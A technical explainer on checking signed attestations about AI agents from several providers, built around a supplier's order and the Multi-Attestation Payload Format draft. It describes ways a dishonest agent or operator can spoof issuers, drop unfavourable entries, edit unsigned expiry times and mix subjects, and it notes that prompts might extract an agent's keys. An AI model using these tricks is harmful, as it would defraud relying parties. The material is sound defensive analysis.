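# Combining attestations about an AI agent from several independent providers

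## What attestations about AI agents say, and who issues them

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task for a person or an organisation and chooses its own next steps. An agent with a budget can search for a part, compare prices, place an order and pay without anyone approving each step. Companies that receive requests from other people's agents therefore want evidence about those agents before dealing with them. One form of evidence is an attestation, a signed statement by one party about an agent, such as that it acts for a certain firm, that a policy allows what it is about to do, or that it has behaved well in the past. Several companies and open-source projects now issue attestations, but these mostly cover different things, so a company that wants to check all of them has to use several at once.

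Suppose a supplier of machine parts receives an order for 4,000 dollars of goods from an AI agent, which names a buyer the supplier has never dealt with. To the supplier's website, the request looks much like one from a malicious bot, because software sent it, perhaps from a data centre, without an ordinary browser. Blocking all such traffic would turn away real customers, but admitting it all would let in fraud. Agarwal, Jones and Thumma (2026), in *Using KYAPay Tokens*, want security services to ask "did a verified human authorize this agent?", a question that ordinary bot detection cannot answer. Even if the answer is yes, the buyer may have authorised the agent to buy only office paper, or the agent may often order the wrong parts and send them back. The supplier makes a false acceptance if it ships goods that the buyer then disowns, and a false refusal if it turns away a good order and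 loses the sale.

The supplier is the relying party, the party that uses attestations to decide whether to let an agent do something. The provider is the organisation that issues and signs an attestation (many specifications say "issuer"). The subject is whatever the attestation is about, which may be the agent itself, an account, a crypto wallet or a piece of code. The gate is the check that turns the attestations into a decision to accept the order, refuse it or refer it to a person. The W3C, the web standards body, uses slightly different terms in its Verifiable Credentials model, which *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes as an issuer-holder-verifier structure. The holder, often the agent, carries the attestation from the provider to the relying party.

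When a buyer's agent gives a supplier an attestation, the supplier doesn't have to trust the agent, but it usually still has to trust the provider that issued the attestation about its content. The exceptions are claims that the supplier could check for itself, such as what a wallet on a public blockchain held at a given moment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines an attestation as a verifiable claim that a counterparty can use "without trusting the issuer on its word", which is true only of these exceptions.

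### Signatures and published keys

A digital signature uses a pair of linked numbers. The provider keeps one, the private key, secret and publishes the other, the public key. To sign a message m, the provider's software computes σ = Sign(private key, m), a short string sent with the message. Anyone with the public key can then compute Verify(public key, m, σ), which returns "valid" only if the matching private key produced σ for exactly that m. If somebody changes 4,000 to 40,000 in the message, the check fails. The provider can safely publish the public key because computing the private key from it would take impractically long.

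The relying party still has to find the right public key. Providers usually publish their public keys in a key set (JWKS, for JSON Web Key Set), a file at a fixed address on the provider's website that lists each key under a short name. The attestation includes the name of the key used to sign it. For example, RNWY, a company that scores the behaviour of agents and wallets, calls its key `rnwy-trust-v1`. Once the relying party has the file, it can check signatures without contacting the provider again. *Multi-Attestation Payload Format* (2026), a draft format for delivering several providers' attestations together, treats each provider's key set as the root of trust for that provider. In practice, this means that anyone who controls the file can decide which signatures are accepted as the provider's.

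A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular private key made the statement and that nobody has altered it since. Pidlisnyi (2026), in *Agent Passport System (APS)*, a draft protocol for agents' identity and authority, states that the signature does not establish that an outside event occurred or that the signed claim is true. A signature will still verify if the provider is mistaken, careless or lying, or if a thief signed the statement with a copy of the provider's private key.

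A signature can show that data is unaltered only for the fields it covers. InsumerAPI reports whether a crypto wallet meets conditions set by the relying party. It signs the result for each condition, but not the expiry time or the tally of passes and failures. Insumer Model, the company behind it, warns that anyone holding a response can change those unsigned fields without invalidating the signature, and tells relying parties to recount the tally from the signed results.

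Vendors sometimes claim more than a signature can prove. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets merchants check signatures from shopping agents, and Visa writes in its developer pages that the check ensures a request comes from a "trustworthy source". A signature cannot show that an agent is trustworthy. Vetting might, and according to VentureBeat, Visa gives an agent its key only after vetting and approving it under Visa's own programme. A merchant who relies on the signature is therefore relying on Visa's judgement of the agent.

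### Three kinds of attestation

Providers attest to many things, including sanctions checks and scans of an agent's source code. Three kinds of attestation are most relevant to the supplier's problem, and a GitHub *Proposal* for a shared vocabulary lists them as separate types.

An identity proof is evidence that the agent controls a given key or identifier, sometimes with proof of whom it acts for. Skyfire, a payments company, has developed one called the KYAPay token (KYA stands for "know your agent"). The current draft of *KYAPay Token* (Jones, 2026), dated 16 November, defines it as a JSON Web Token, a compact signed format that many websites already use for logins. *KYAPay Token Exchange* (Agarwal, 2026) explains that the token identifies both the person or organisation the agent acts for (the principal) and the agent or the platform it runs on. In the July version, Agarwal and Jones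 (2026) call the token a strong signal that a human is behind a request, which is Skyfire's own claim. They also say that the token does not aim to define agent identity in full.

Some identity proofs establish much less. In APS, an agent signs its own "passport", and a valid passport shows only that the agent held the matching private key. Under Pidlisnyi's July draft, the relying party grades what it knows about the principal, such as a buyer. A buyer's name that appears only in the agent's passport is "self-asserted". If the buyer has signed a separate record that names the agent, and the buyer's key passes verification, the claim is "principal-attested". For the top grade, the relying party must also have verified the buyer's identity by its own rules.

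A policy decision is a policy engine's answer on whether a given action is allowed. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026), which describes its author's own system, reports that the Zurich company MolTrust has issued signed decisions of this kind since March 2026. The buyer's side first writes the agent's limits into a signed file. In Kroehl's sample, a purchasing agent may place orders with one shop but may not touch the shop's administration pages. It may make at most 20 requests an hour, between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Zurich time, and may deal only with counterparties whose trust score is at least 60. MolTrust compares each proposed action with the file and returns a "deny" for anything the file does not expressly allow. The action is blocked only if some party acts on that decision.

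A policy engine's decision can be more than yes or no. In APS, the decision is permit, deny or narrow, where "narrow" allows the action with reduced authority. A permit covers one action, once, and expires quickly. In the July draft's sample records, the agent declares its request at 12:00:00 and the permit expires at 12:00:05. The decision doesn't show what happened afterwards. In one of the project's test cases, the decision is "deny" but the action went ahead anyway. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) also separates evidence that a request satisfies a policy from evidence of what the agent did.

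The last kind of attestation is the trust score, a number or grade a provider uses to summarise an agent's record or risk. RNWY signs a score together with a tier derived from it, the date of the last update, and flags for signs of Sybil behaviour, in which one operator poses as many independent parties. Its attestation lasts 24 hours by default, much longer than a five-second permit. The longer period is reasonable because a summary of past conduct changes slowly.

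A single number can hide a good deal. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), a draft specification for groups of cooperating agents, gives a scale from 0 to 1000 and default weights for five components:

score = 0.25 × policy compliance + 0.15 × resource efficiency + 0.20 × output quality + 0.25 × security posture + 0.15 × collaboration health

Suppose that each component also runs from 0 to 1000 and that the score is a weighted sum. An agent with full marks on everything except policy compliance, where it scores zero, would get 750, which is above the default threshold of 700 for trusting another agent. A newly registered agent with no record starts at 500, so a supplier that receives only the number cannot tell it from an agent with a middling record.

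### The supplier's order

The agent that wants to place the 4,000-dollar order presents one attestation of each kind. A different company signed each one with its own key, and all three signatures are valid.

| Attestation | What the provider has signed | What the supplier still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Identity proof, from provider A | The agent controls a certain key and acts for the buyer | Whether the buyer lets it spend 4,000 dollars |
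| Policy decision, from provider B | The buyer's policy permits this order | Whether B worked from the buyer's current policy |
| Trust score, from provider C | 82 out of 100 | What 82 predicts about an order of this size |

A favourable answer in one row does not imply a favourable answer in another. A well-identified agent may be exceeding its limits, and an agent within its limits may still be unreliable. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* makes this point about banks, where a credential that shows who is acting, and under what delegated authority, does not establish the agent's reliability, which is a separate claim. The supplier could require all three answers to be favourable, or let a strong answer in one row make up for a weak one in another. It could also leave that choice to somebody else, which raises the question of authority.

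### Three meanings of "single authority"

Companies in this field like to say that their systems need no central authority, but the phrase can refer to three different jobs.

One party may issue all the statements about an agent. In Microsoft's AgentMesh, for instance, the registry's trust score is authoritative, and the score an agent reports for itself is only informational. The supplier in the example has three attestations, each from a different company, so it does not depend on a single issuer.

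One party may combine attestations into a verdict, regardless of who issued them. Insumer Model reports that AsterPay, a company that screens wallets for payments between agents, builds a trust score from seven dimensions, four of which use data from InsumerAPI. It also reports that no person reviews a wallet that qualifies. A merchant who acts on such a score relies on AsterPay's judgment, even though the data comes from several sources. Alternatively, the relying party can combine the attestations itself. APS leans toward this approach, since Pidlisnyi's July draft leaves the weighing and scoring of attestations to each deployment.

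One party may also decide who is allowed to issue attestations. Someone has to, because anyone can generate a key pair and publish a key set. A dishonest buyer could set up its own "provider" and give its agent a validly signed score of 99 out of 100. Insumer Model compares its approach to the certificates behind secure websites, where each certificate authority signs with its own key. The comparison leaves out that browser makers keep lists of the certificate authorities they accept, and that a certificate from any other issuer produces a warning. Visa's programme also controls admission, but it admits agents rather than providers.

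A system can avoid one of these dependencies and keep another. In a post on nine providers that sign attestations independently, Insumer Model writes that "No central authority makes the trust call", and relying parties can check every signature themselves. However, one piece of software, which Insumer Model calls the orchestrator, collects all nine attestations in response to a single request. Its code is open, so a relying party could run its own copy, but a party that uses the hosted service depends on it to query all nine providers and pass on their answers. Kroehl acknowledges a similar mixture at MolTrust, where anyone can check the evidence but one organisation runs the registry.

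### How much of this is in use

The field is young, and much of it consists mainly of written specifications. APS and KYAPay are both Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the main standards body for internet protocols. Internet-Drafts lapse after six months unless renewed. In the 271-page September version of APS, Pidlisnyi notes that the IETF has no working group chartered for AI agent identity. *Multi-Attestation Payload Format* is a draft from March 2026. Microsoft's specification describes endorsements, in which one party vouches for an agent, but leaves signing them to a later version.

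The services that do run are small. Kroehl puts MolTrust's registry at "dozens of agents and endorsements" and says that nobody has yet tested its defences against fake identities under attack. He contrasts it with a marketplace that reports 69,000 bots and 165 million transactions worth $50 million. That is about 30 cents a transaction, so even the busy part of this economy offers little experience with $4,000 orders.

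Most figures of this kind come from the providers themselves. The best independent measurement covers a related system, ERC-8004, a set of public blockchain registries where anyone can list an agent and leave feedback about it. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected all listings and feedback on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found more than 170,000 registered agents, but only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file with at least one working service address. They flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the chain, as coordinated fakes. Removing the flagged feedback left 87% of the rated agents on Base with no valid feedback. Faking or wrecking a reputation cost a median of about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two chains. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026)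 cites a second study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, that also found many registrations but little real operation.

These percentages describe open feedback on a blockchain and do not apply to attestations signed by a named provider. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for signed attestations. The two systems are connected, however. According to Insumer Model, RNWY ties its trust scores to agent identifiers from registries that include ERC-8004.

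## Checking a bundle of attestations signed by different providers

A supplier that accepts attestations from several providers has to find the right key for each one, check the signature and read the result. If each provider uses its own layout, the supplier needs separate software for each. A bundle, which is a set of attestations from different providers delivered together, avoids this if all the entries follow one layout. The *Multi-Attestation Payload Format*, a draft dated 23 March 2026, defines such a layout and a procedure for checking a bundle. The procedure checks only whether each signature matches a published key, so a supplier that shipped to every agent that passed would also ship to agents with very poor trust scores and to agents whose owners had invented a provider.

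### Four providers and no outer signature

The format came out of a discussion among developers working with ERC-8183, a proposed Ethereum standard for commerce between agents. It covers four providers, InsumerAPI, RNWY, Maiat and ThoughtProof. Maiat scores how well an agent has done past jobs, and ThoughtProof has several AI models criticise an agent's reasoning before the agent acts. Insumer Model writes that the four teams arrived at the same design "without coordination", each signing with its own key and publishing that key. This is an overstatement for RNWY, which was still returning unsigned data when the first proposal for a shared format appeared and had to add a signature to take part.

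In this format, the bundle is only a container, and each entry keeps its own provider's signature. The designers decided against having one party collect the attestations and sign the whole bundle because that would add another signing key and another party to trust. *Wallet State Attestation* (Borthwick, 2026), an Internet-Draft about InsumerAPI's own attestations, likewise states that a signature by someone who wraps or repackages an attestation gives the attestation no authority.

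The drawback is that nobody confirms that the bundle is complete. An outer signature would fix this only if the signer were independent of the agent, since an agent that signs its own bundle can leave out attestations before signing.

### What a bundle contains

A bundle has a version number, a list of current attestations and a list of expired ones. Each list entry has eight fields.

| Field | What it holds | Does the provider's signature cover it? |
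|---|---|---|
| `issuer` | The provider's name, written as a web address | No |
| `type` | The kind of attestation, such as `behavioral_trust` | No |
| `kid` | The name of the signing key | No |
| `alg` | The signature algorithm | No |
| `jwks` | The address of the provider's key set | No |
| `signed` | The content, such as a score | Yes, unless `sig` holds a whole token |
| `sig` | A bare signature, or a whole JSON Web Token | It is the signature, or contains it |
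| `expiry` | The time at which the attestation lapses | No |

InsumerAPI and RNWY normally put the content in `signed` and a bare signature in `sig`. Maiat and ThoughtProof put a JSON Web Token in `sig`. The token contains both the content and the signature, so `signed` can stay empty. It can also include signed copies of other fields, such as the key name, but the copies in the table remain unsigned.

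The order of the entries has no meaning. The relying party picks out entries by `type` and keeps the list of types it requires in its own settings. If the bundle carried this list, the sender could change it.

### The published procedure

Suppose the supplier requires two attestations for the 4,000-dollar order. One is a `wallet_state` entry from InsumerAPI, showing that the buyer's wallet holds at least 4,000 USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar. The other is a `behavioral_trust` entry with RNWY's score for the agent. The supplier's software goes through each entry as follows:

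1. It checks the expiry. If the entry has no `expiry` field, the software adds the provider's default lifetime to the time given in the content. If it finds no time at all, it skips this step.
2. It looks at the form of the signature. Exactly two dots in `sig` mean a JSON Web Token, and anything else is a bare signature.
3. It downloads the key set from the address in `jwks` and finds the key named in `kid`. The draft recommends keeping a copy of the key set for an hour.
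4. It checks the signature against that key.
5. After the last entry, it checks that every required type has at least one entry with a verified signature. If so, it returns `valid: true`.

The first step is ambiguous. If an RNWY entry has no `expiry` field, the procedure applies RNWY's default lifetime of 24 hours, but the draft's security notes recommend a default of no more than 30 minutes. A three-hour-old score would pass or fail depending on which passage the programmer followed.

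The fourth step can also go wrong. To check a bare signature, the software has to turn the content back into exactly the text that the provider signed. An extra space or a change in the order of the fields makes a genuine signature fail. Borthwick therefore requires software that checks InsumerAPI's older signatures to preserve the order of the fields. The supplier will probably notice these false refusals when customers complain. False acceptances, which result from the gaps below, are harder to notice.

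### A signed refusal passes

Suppose the buyer's wallet holds 12 dollars and RNWY gives the agent a score of 9. InsumerAPI signs the answer `pass: false`, and RNWY signs the score. Both signatures are genuine and both required attestation types are present, so the procedure returns `valid: true`. Similarly, ThoughtProof signs one of four verdicts (ALLOW, HOLD, UNCERTAIN or DISSENT), and a signed DISSENT satisfies the requirement just as a signed ALLOW does.

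The draft explicitly leaves policy to the relying party, and the comment beside `valid` in the sample code lists only three checks: the required types are present, their signatures are verified, and they have not expired. But the function accepts only a list of types, so a programmer cannot specify "a score of at least 70", and a result called `valid` is easy to mistake for approval. The supplier needs to set a required value for each required type.

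For a wallet attestation, the required value has to include the condition that InsumerAPI evaluated, because the caller sets that condition and may be the agent itself. An agent whose wallet holds 12 dollars can ask whether it holds at least 1 dollar and receive a genuine `pass: true`. It can even label that condition "holds 4,000 USDC", because InsumerAPI signs the caller's label without checking that it is true. Insumer Model tells relying parties to compare the condition itself, which the signature covers.

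Each result also includes a hash of the condition, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the condition changes. The supplier can compare this with the hash of the condition it wants, but "at least 5,000 USDC" has a different hash from "at least 4,000 USDC", even though any wallet that meets the first also meets the second. Writing the token's address in lower case instead of mixed case also changes the hash. A supplier that lets agents bring their own wallet attestations would do better to compare the token, blockchain and amount separately.

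The draft allows `signed` to be empty in entries that contain a JSON Web Token but does not require it, so an agent could take a genuine ThoughtProof token with the verdict DISSENT and add a made-up `signed` field with the verdict ALLOW. Software that verified the token and then read `signed` would find ALLOW. To prevent this, the supplier's software should read the answer only from the text that the signature covers.

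The draft also differs from its publisher's description of how failed signatures are handled. Insumer Model writes that any failed signature makes the result invalid. In the draft's pseudocode, a failed signature makes the result invalid only if it leaves a required type without a verified entry. A forged entry of some other type appears in the detailed results, but `valid` remains true.

### Anyone can act as a provider

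The procedure takes the address of the key set from the entry it is checking, so a dishonest buyer can sign its own score of 99 and pass it off as another provider's. The buyer labels the entry `behavioral_trust`, gives RNWY as the `issuer`, and puts its own website in `jwks`. The supplier's software downloads the buyer's key, finds that the signature matches, and counts the requirement as met without comparing `issuer` with `jwks`. The draft recommends tying each provider to its expected key-set address, but only for "high-security deployments".

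*Verifiable Intent* (Borthwick and Msebenzi, 2026) explains that software downloading an unknown provider's key set over a secure connection can confirm which website served the file, but not whether that website belongs to the intended provider. The draft concerns mandates, which are signed files in which a user sets limits on what an agent may do. Under the draft, a mandate that requires an attestation must also name the acceptable provider and key, so that an agent cannot substitute others.

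The supplier can get the same protection from a fixed list in its own settings. For each attestation type, the list gives the accepted provider, the address of its key set and the algorithm it uses. The software uses these values and ignores those in the bundle. A general list of trusted providers would not be enough, because `type` is unsigned. An agent with a good Maiat score for past jobs and a bad RNWY score could relabel the Maiat entry as `behavioral_trust`, and the signature would still match a trusted provider's key.

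A supplier that uses only addresses from its own fixed list also mostly avoids a risk to its network. If its software downloads from any address in a bundle, an attacker can make it contact private machines inside the company. For software that has to fetch addresses it is given, Borthwick and Msebenzi's rules include refusing private address ranges, setting short time limits and following at most one redirect.

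Maintaining the list takes work because somebody at the supplier has to decide whether to accept each new provider, even though the checking code stays the same whether there are four providers or ten, as Insumer Model advertises. Borthwick and Msebenzi recommend confirming a new provider's identity through a second channel, for example by comparing its key with a fingerprint published somewhere other than its own website. The supplier could also import a list from somebody else, who would then decide which providers count. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials for Recognition v0.9* (2026) defines a data format for lists of recognised issuers.

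Another choice is whether to list individual keys or only the key-set address. If the list contains individual keys, the supplier will refuse genuine attestations whenever a provider changes its key, until somebody updates the list. Listing only the address avoids this problem, but the supplier will then also accept any key that an intruder manages to add there.

### Unfavourable entries can disappear

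Because nobody signs the bundle as a whole, the agent can delete entries before sending it. The procedure reports a missing attestation only if the supplier requires that type, so the agent can leave out optional ones unnoticed. Suppose the supplier requires the wallet attestation and rejects any RNWY score below 70, but doesn't require a score. An agent with a score of 9 can avoid rejection by leaving it out. A supplier that would refuse an order over a bad score therefore has to treat a missing score as a reason to refuse.

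Some entries will be missing for reasons unrelated to the agent. For example, when InsumerAPI cannot read the blockchain data it needs, it returns an error instead of a signed attestation. It advises the caller to retry after two to five seconds and warns developers not to treat the error as a failed check. The supplier can report the error to the agent and invite it to try again, but should not ship the goods in the meantime.

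An agent can still choose between two genuine attestations even if the supplier refuses incomplete bundles. Suppose RNWY gives an agent a score of 80 in the morning. At noon the agent cheats a customer, and RNWY cuts the score to 35. The morning's attestation is valid for 24 hours by default, so the agent can keep presenting it all afternoon. The supplier cannot tell from the bundle that a newer score exists. It can reduce this risk by accepting only recently signed scores, or avoid most of it by getting the current score directly from RNWY, which does not require an account. In Borthwick and Msebenzi's design, the relying party always fetches the attestation itself.

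Their design also protects the list of requirements. The user's signature covers every requirement in the mandate, so an agent that deletes one invalidates the signature. The supplier in this example does not need that protection because the agent never handles the supplier's requirements.

*Multi-Attestation Payload Format* suggests that a relying party sign the whole bundle if it needs to protect it. The signature would let the relying party detect changes as the bundle moves between its own systems, but it would not reveal anything the agent had removed before the bundle was signed.

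### An old answer can look fresh

The `expiry` field is unsigned, but the draft makes it authoritative whenever it is present. Suppose InsumerAPI attests at 12:00 that the buyer's wallet holds 4,000 USDC, with an expiry time of 12:30. The buyer empties the wallet at 12:05. At 17:00 the agent changes the expiry to next year and presents the attestation, and the signature still verifies because it doesn't cover that field.

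The supplier can avoid this by computing the age from a time inside the signed content:

age = time now − signed time

It then rejects anything older than its own limit, regardless of `expiry`. Since 1 September 2026, Insumer Model's specification has included a related check, which rejects a wallet attestation if the expiry is more than 30 minutes after the signed time, or 5 minutes if the attestation concerns a delegation of authority. This check catches the edited expiry at 17:00 but does not help at 12:20, when the original attestation is still within its 30 minutes and the wallet is already empty.

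A shorter limit narrows that gap. In October, Insumer Model added a recommended default of 120 seconds for decisions that take effect immediately, such as accepting a payment. Borthwick and Msebenzi allow no default, so whoever writes the requirement must state a maximum age, though the provider's own expiry applies if it comes sooner. They also describe narrowing the remaining gap by making the check and the action a single operation, so that either both take effect or neither does.

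The supplier has to choose the right signed time. Insumer Model measures the 120 seconds from the timestamp of the blockchain data it read, which is a little earlier than the time of signing. RNWY signs both the time of the attestation and the time it last updated the score. A supplier that looks only at the signing time would not know if an RNWY attestation signed a minute ago contained a score from last week.

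Even a fresh attestation can be used twice. An agent with 4,000 USDC could place two 4,000-dollar orders within two minutes and support both with the same wallet attestation. For payments, Borthwick and Msebenzi require relying parties to record the identifier of each attestation they accept and refuse any attestation whose identifier they have already recorded. InsumerAPI includes an identifier in the signed content, so the supplier can do this. But the record covers only one supplier, so the agent could still show the same attestation to another. An attestation about a balance also does not reserve the money, so the supplier still has to receive payment before shipping.

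### A repaired check

The supplier can put all these repairs into one table of rules and one short function. The limits of one hour and 70 points are only examples.

```
rules = {
  wallet_state: {
    provider:   InsumerAPI
    time:       when InsumerAPI read the blockchain
    max_age:    120 seconds
    single_use: yes
    favourable: pass is true, and the condition is
                "at least 4,000 USDC" on the right blockchain
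  }
  behavioral_trust: {
    provider:   RNWY
    time:       when RNWY signed the attestation
    max_age:    1 hour
    single_use: no
    favourable: score is at least 70, with no Sybil flags
  }
}

function check_bundle(bundle, rules, now):
    problems = []
    for each type and rule in rules:
        entries = all current entries labelled with this type
        if there is not exactly one entry:
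            add "missing or duplicated" to problems
            continue with the next type

        # key address and algorithm come from the supplier's list
        key = find_key(rule.provider, entry.kid)
        content = verified_content(entry, key)
        if there is no key or no verified content:
            add "not verified" to problems
            continue with the next type

        age = now - signed time in content, as named in rule.time
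        if age is missing, below -60 seconds or above rule.max_age:
            add "wrong age" to problems
        if content includes a signed expiry that has passed:
            add "expired" to problems
        if rule.single_use and content.id is missing or already used:
            add "cannot be used again" to problems
        if content does not meet rule.favourable:
            add "unfavourable" to problems

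    return problems
```

The supplier goes ahead only if the list of problems is empty. For the agent with 12 dollars and a score of 9, the function returns "unfavourable" twice, whereas the published procedure returned `valid: true`. `verified_content` returns only the text the signature covers, so an invented `signed` field beside a token has no effect. The limit of −60 seconds allows a provider's clock to run up to a minute fast but rejects attestations dated further into the future.

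The loop goes through the supplier's rules rather than the entries in the bundle, so a missing entry always produces a problem and extra entries of other types have no effect. The function continues after the first problem, as Borthwick and Msebenzi require of relying parties, so that the supplier's records show every problem. If the supplier accepts the order, it has to mark the wallet attestation as used in the same step. Otherwise two orders that arrive together could both pass before either is recorded.

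A bundle can pass this check even if the wallet belongs to one agent and the trust score to another, so the supplier also needs to compare the attestations' subjects.

### What later versions changed

No new version of the bundle format seems to have appeared since March 2026. The number of providers grew to nine within weeks, but InsumerAPI's post about them, apparently from April, describes no fixed list of accepted providers and no required values. It proposes one new field, to show whether an attestation concerns the wallet in the request.

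The orchestrator described in the same post helps with missing entries. A supplier that runs its own copy receives the providers' answers directly, so the agent cannot remove any.

InsumerAPI's own attestations have changed more. In the May version of his draft, Borthwick required relying parties to check the expiry time but left it unsigned. He advised anyone worried about tampering to use a JSON Web Token, which has a signed expiry. The September version keeps that advice and also recommends, but does not require, the comparison with the signed time. This closes the expiry gap for wallet attestations if the relying party makes the comparison.

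The September version also distinguishes two kinds of failure. An attestation is "refuted" if its signature fails under the named key, and "unverifiable" if the software cannot find that key. The supplier should refuse both, but the first suggests tampering, while the second may only mean that the supplier's copy of the key set is out of date. The draft treats combining attestations from different providers as out of scope, so it does not fix the bundle format.

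Another change makes the March procedure reject genuine attestations. Since June 2026, InsumerAPI has used a new signing method for customers with newly issued access keys. Before signing, it sorts the fields into a standard order and adds a label for the type of message. The label stops anyone from passing off a signature on one type of InsumerAPI message as a signature on another. Software that follows the March procedure leaves out the label, so it checks the signature against the wrong text and reports a failure. The supplier can either add the new method to its software or ask for the JSON Web Token, which includes the exact text that InsumerAPI signed.

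## Making sure every attestation is about the same agent

A fraudster can assemble a convincing bundle for the supplier without forging anything. They set up a new agent and get it a genuine identity proof in the name of a shell company. Then they ask RNWY for the score of somebody else's well-regarded agent and receive a signed score of 82, because RNWY answers anyone. Finally, they pick a wallet with a large balance from a public blockchain and ask InsumerAPI whether it holds at least 4,000 USDC. The signatures are all genuine and recent and the answers are all favourable, so the repaired `check_bundle` function reports no problems.

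Each provider correctly answered a question about a different subject, but the supplier read the answers as if they described one agent. Okutomi calls this "context diversion" in *A Verifier-Side Acceptance Profile for Channel-Bound Agent Identity and Authorization*, an Internet-Draft from July 2026. The draft's rule is that the relying party should refuse unless the grant of authority, the proof of key possession, the connection and its own policy all describe the same interaction.

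### What each attestation names

To catch the fraudster, the supplier has to look at the name inside each signed statement. The providers use different kinds of name.

| Attestation | What its signed content names |
|---|---|
| InsumerAPI, raw form | Usually no wallet, only the condition and the result |
| InsumerAPI, token form | One wallet address |
| RNWY trust score | An agent or wallet identifier, with its blockchain and registry |
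| Maiat job record | An agent identifier |
| ThoughtProof verdict | A hash of the claim that ThoughtProof examined |
| AgentGraph security grade | A code repository |

The first five rows follow the signed fields listed in *Multi-Attestation Payload Format*. The raw wallet attestation is the most unusual, because it can show that a wallet holds 4,000 USDC without identifying the wallet. Borthwick acknowledges in his September draft that someone who receives it second-hand generally cannot tie it to a wallet. The raw form is adequate if the supplier makes the request itself, since the supplier knows which wallet it asked about. When the agent delivers the attestation, the supplier needs the token form, which names the wallet in a signed field called `sub`.

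Even `sub` identifies only one wallet, although a single request can cover wallets on unrelated blockchains. If a request covers both an Ethereum and a Solana wallet, `sub` identifies the Ethereum one. A fraudster could therefore submit their own Ethereum wallet with a stranger's rich Solana wallet and receive a token that identifies only the fraudster's wallet. Insumer Model advises callers to send a separate request for each family of blockchains. A supplier that accepts tokens from agents should refuse any token whose results cover more than one family.

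AgentGraph scans source code for vulnerabilities and grades it from A to F. *feat(crosswalk): add AgentGraph crosswalk file* (kenneives, 2026), a contribution to a shared vocabulary that the project merged on 8 May, describes the grade as belonging to a repository and the scan history as showing that the code, rather than any agent, has continued. A hundred operators could run agents from one A-graded repository, each with different instructions. Another operator could point to that repository while running different code.

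ThoughtProof's verdict is about a piece of reasoning. To use it, the supplier must have the text of the original claim, recompute the hash, and check that the text describes this order.

### How many providers name the wallet

In a post of 10 April 2026, Borthwick (2026) counted five of the nine providers as having "shipped wallet binding", meaning that they accept a wallet address and return a signed attestation about that wallet. The five were InsumerAPI, AgentGraph, APS, the sanctions screener Revettr and the identity provider AgentID. He gave a different reason for each of the others:

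- Maiat accepted a wallet address, but returned the record of a reference identity if the wallet had no job history.
- SAR, which records whether agents kept past commitments, repeated the wallet address in its response but left it out of the signed content.
- RNWY organised its scores by agent identifiers from public registries.
- ThoughtProof judges an action rather than whoever takes it, so it leaves wallets out by design.

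InsumerAPI reports, in an undated description of its hosted service SkyeProfile, that RNWY and SAR now also put the wallet address inside the signed content. By InsumerAPI's account, this raises the count to seven of nine, and only Maiat and ThoughtProof still leave the address out of the signed content. SAR's older receipts still lack a signed address.

Both counts are generous because they include InsumerAPI, whose raw attestations mostly omit the wallet, and AgentGraph, which grades a repository. A supplier therefore cannot always tell from a counted provider's attestation whose wallet the provider checked.

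A provider may also support wallets in general but have no data on a particular one. SkyeProfile's demonstration used the wallet of Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Of the nine attestations in April, two were about his wallet, one had his address outside the signed content, and six contained reference data about something else. Maiat's fallback is particularly risky for a supplier because a new agent with no record could present another identity's validly signed record. Maiat signs an agent identifier, so a supplier that compares it with the new agent's identifier will notice the mismatch.

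InsumerAPI proposed a field called `subject_binding` to label the three cases, and suggested that relying parties treat reference data as background context. That is too lenient for the supplier's decision. A score about somebody else is not evidence about this agent, so the gate should treat it as missing. The label also needs a signature, or the agent could change it. According to InsumerAPI, AgentID already signs it.

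### Proving that the agent holds the key

A matching name helps only if the agent can show that the name is its own. Attestations pass through logs, other companies' servers and the text a language model reads while it works, and anyone who copies one can present it. *Delegated Authority Evaluations*, a working-group report for the Decentralized Identity Foundation (Zagidulin and Caballero, 17 November 2026), warns against bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, because a stolen one is "as good as the original".

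The usual defence is a challenge that only the holder of the private key can answer:

1. The supplier's server picks a random number n that it has never used before and sends it to the agent.
2. The agent's software builds a message m from n, the supplier's web address, a hash of the order and the time. It returns σ = Sign(private key, m).
3. The supplier computes Verify(public key, m, σ). It takes the public key from the identity proof, where the provider has signed it, and never from the agent's own message.
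4. The supplier checks that the address, the order and the time in m are the right ones, then marks n as used.

A recording of an earlier answer fails because it contains a different n. The web address prevents a relay, in which a dishonest shop passes the supplier's challenge to an honest agent that is shopping there. The honest agent would put the dishonest shop's address in its message, so the supplier would reject it. The hash of the order stops anyone from using the answer for other goods.

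Okutomi also ties the proof to the particular encrypted connection between the agent and the relying party. This is stricter, but the connection must end at the supplier's own software. Many websites sit behind another company's network that decrypts the traffic first, so they need a separate arrangement.

The third step works only if the attestation contains the agent's public key, which is why CapiscIO's specification for signed agent badges makes that key a required field. A wallet has its own key pair, so it can answer the same challenge.

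InsumerAPI had this problem in its own billing. Customers used to identify a payment by its transaction hash, which anyone can read on the blockchain. InsumerAPI now also requires the wallet that paid to sign a short text naming the payment. Its attestations don't require such a signature, and Insumer Model warns that they do not show who controls the wallet, so the supplier has to check that itself.

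Possession of a key does not prove which agent is using it. Okutomi points out that whoever created the agent may have kept a copy of its key or access to it. An agent can also share its key or pass on requests for other software, so Zagidulin and Caballero consider a rule against further delegation useless. They would keep the key outside the agent, in a more predictable component, because a clever prompt might extract any secret that the agent can read. A valid answer would then show that the component signed it, but not which model wrote the order.

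### Linking a key, a wallet and a registry entry

Suppose the agent has answered the challenge with key K. The wallet attestation is for wallet W, and RNWY's score is for entry R in an ERC-8004 registry. Nothing in these three identifiers shows that they belong to the same agent.

*Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (Kroehl, 2026), a September draft for signed mandates, discusses the same difficulty for a principal who has identifiers in two systems. The draft has no rule for deriving one identifier from the other, so somebody has to supply a table that maps them. An identifier with no entry is "unresolved", which Kroehl treats as a missing input rather than a conflict. Likewise, the supplier should not count an unlinked score, but it should not accuse the agent of fraud either.

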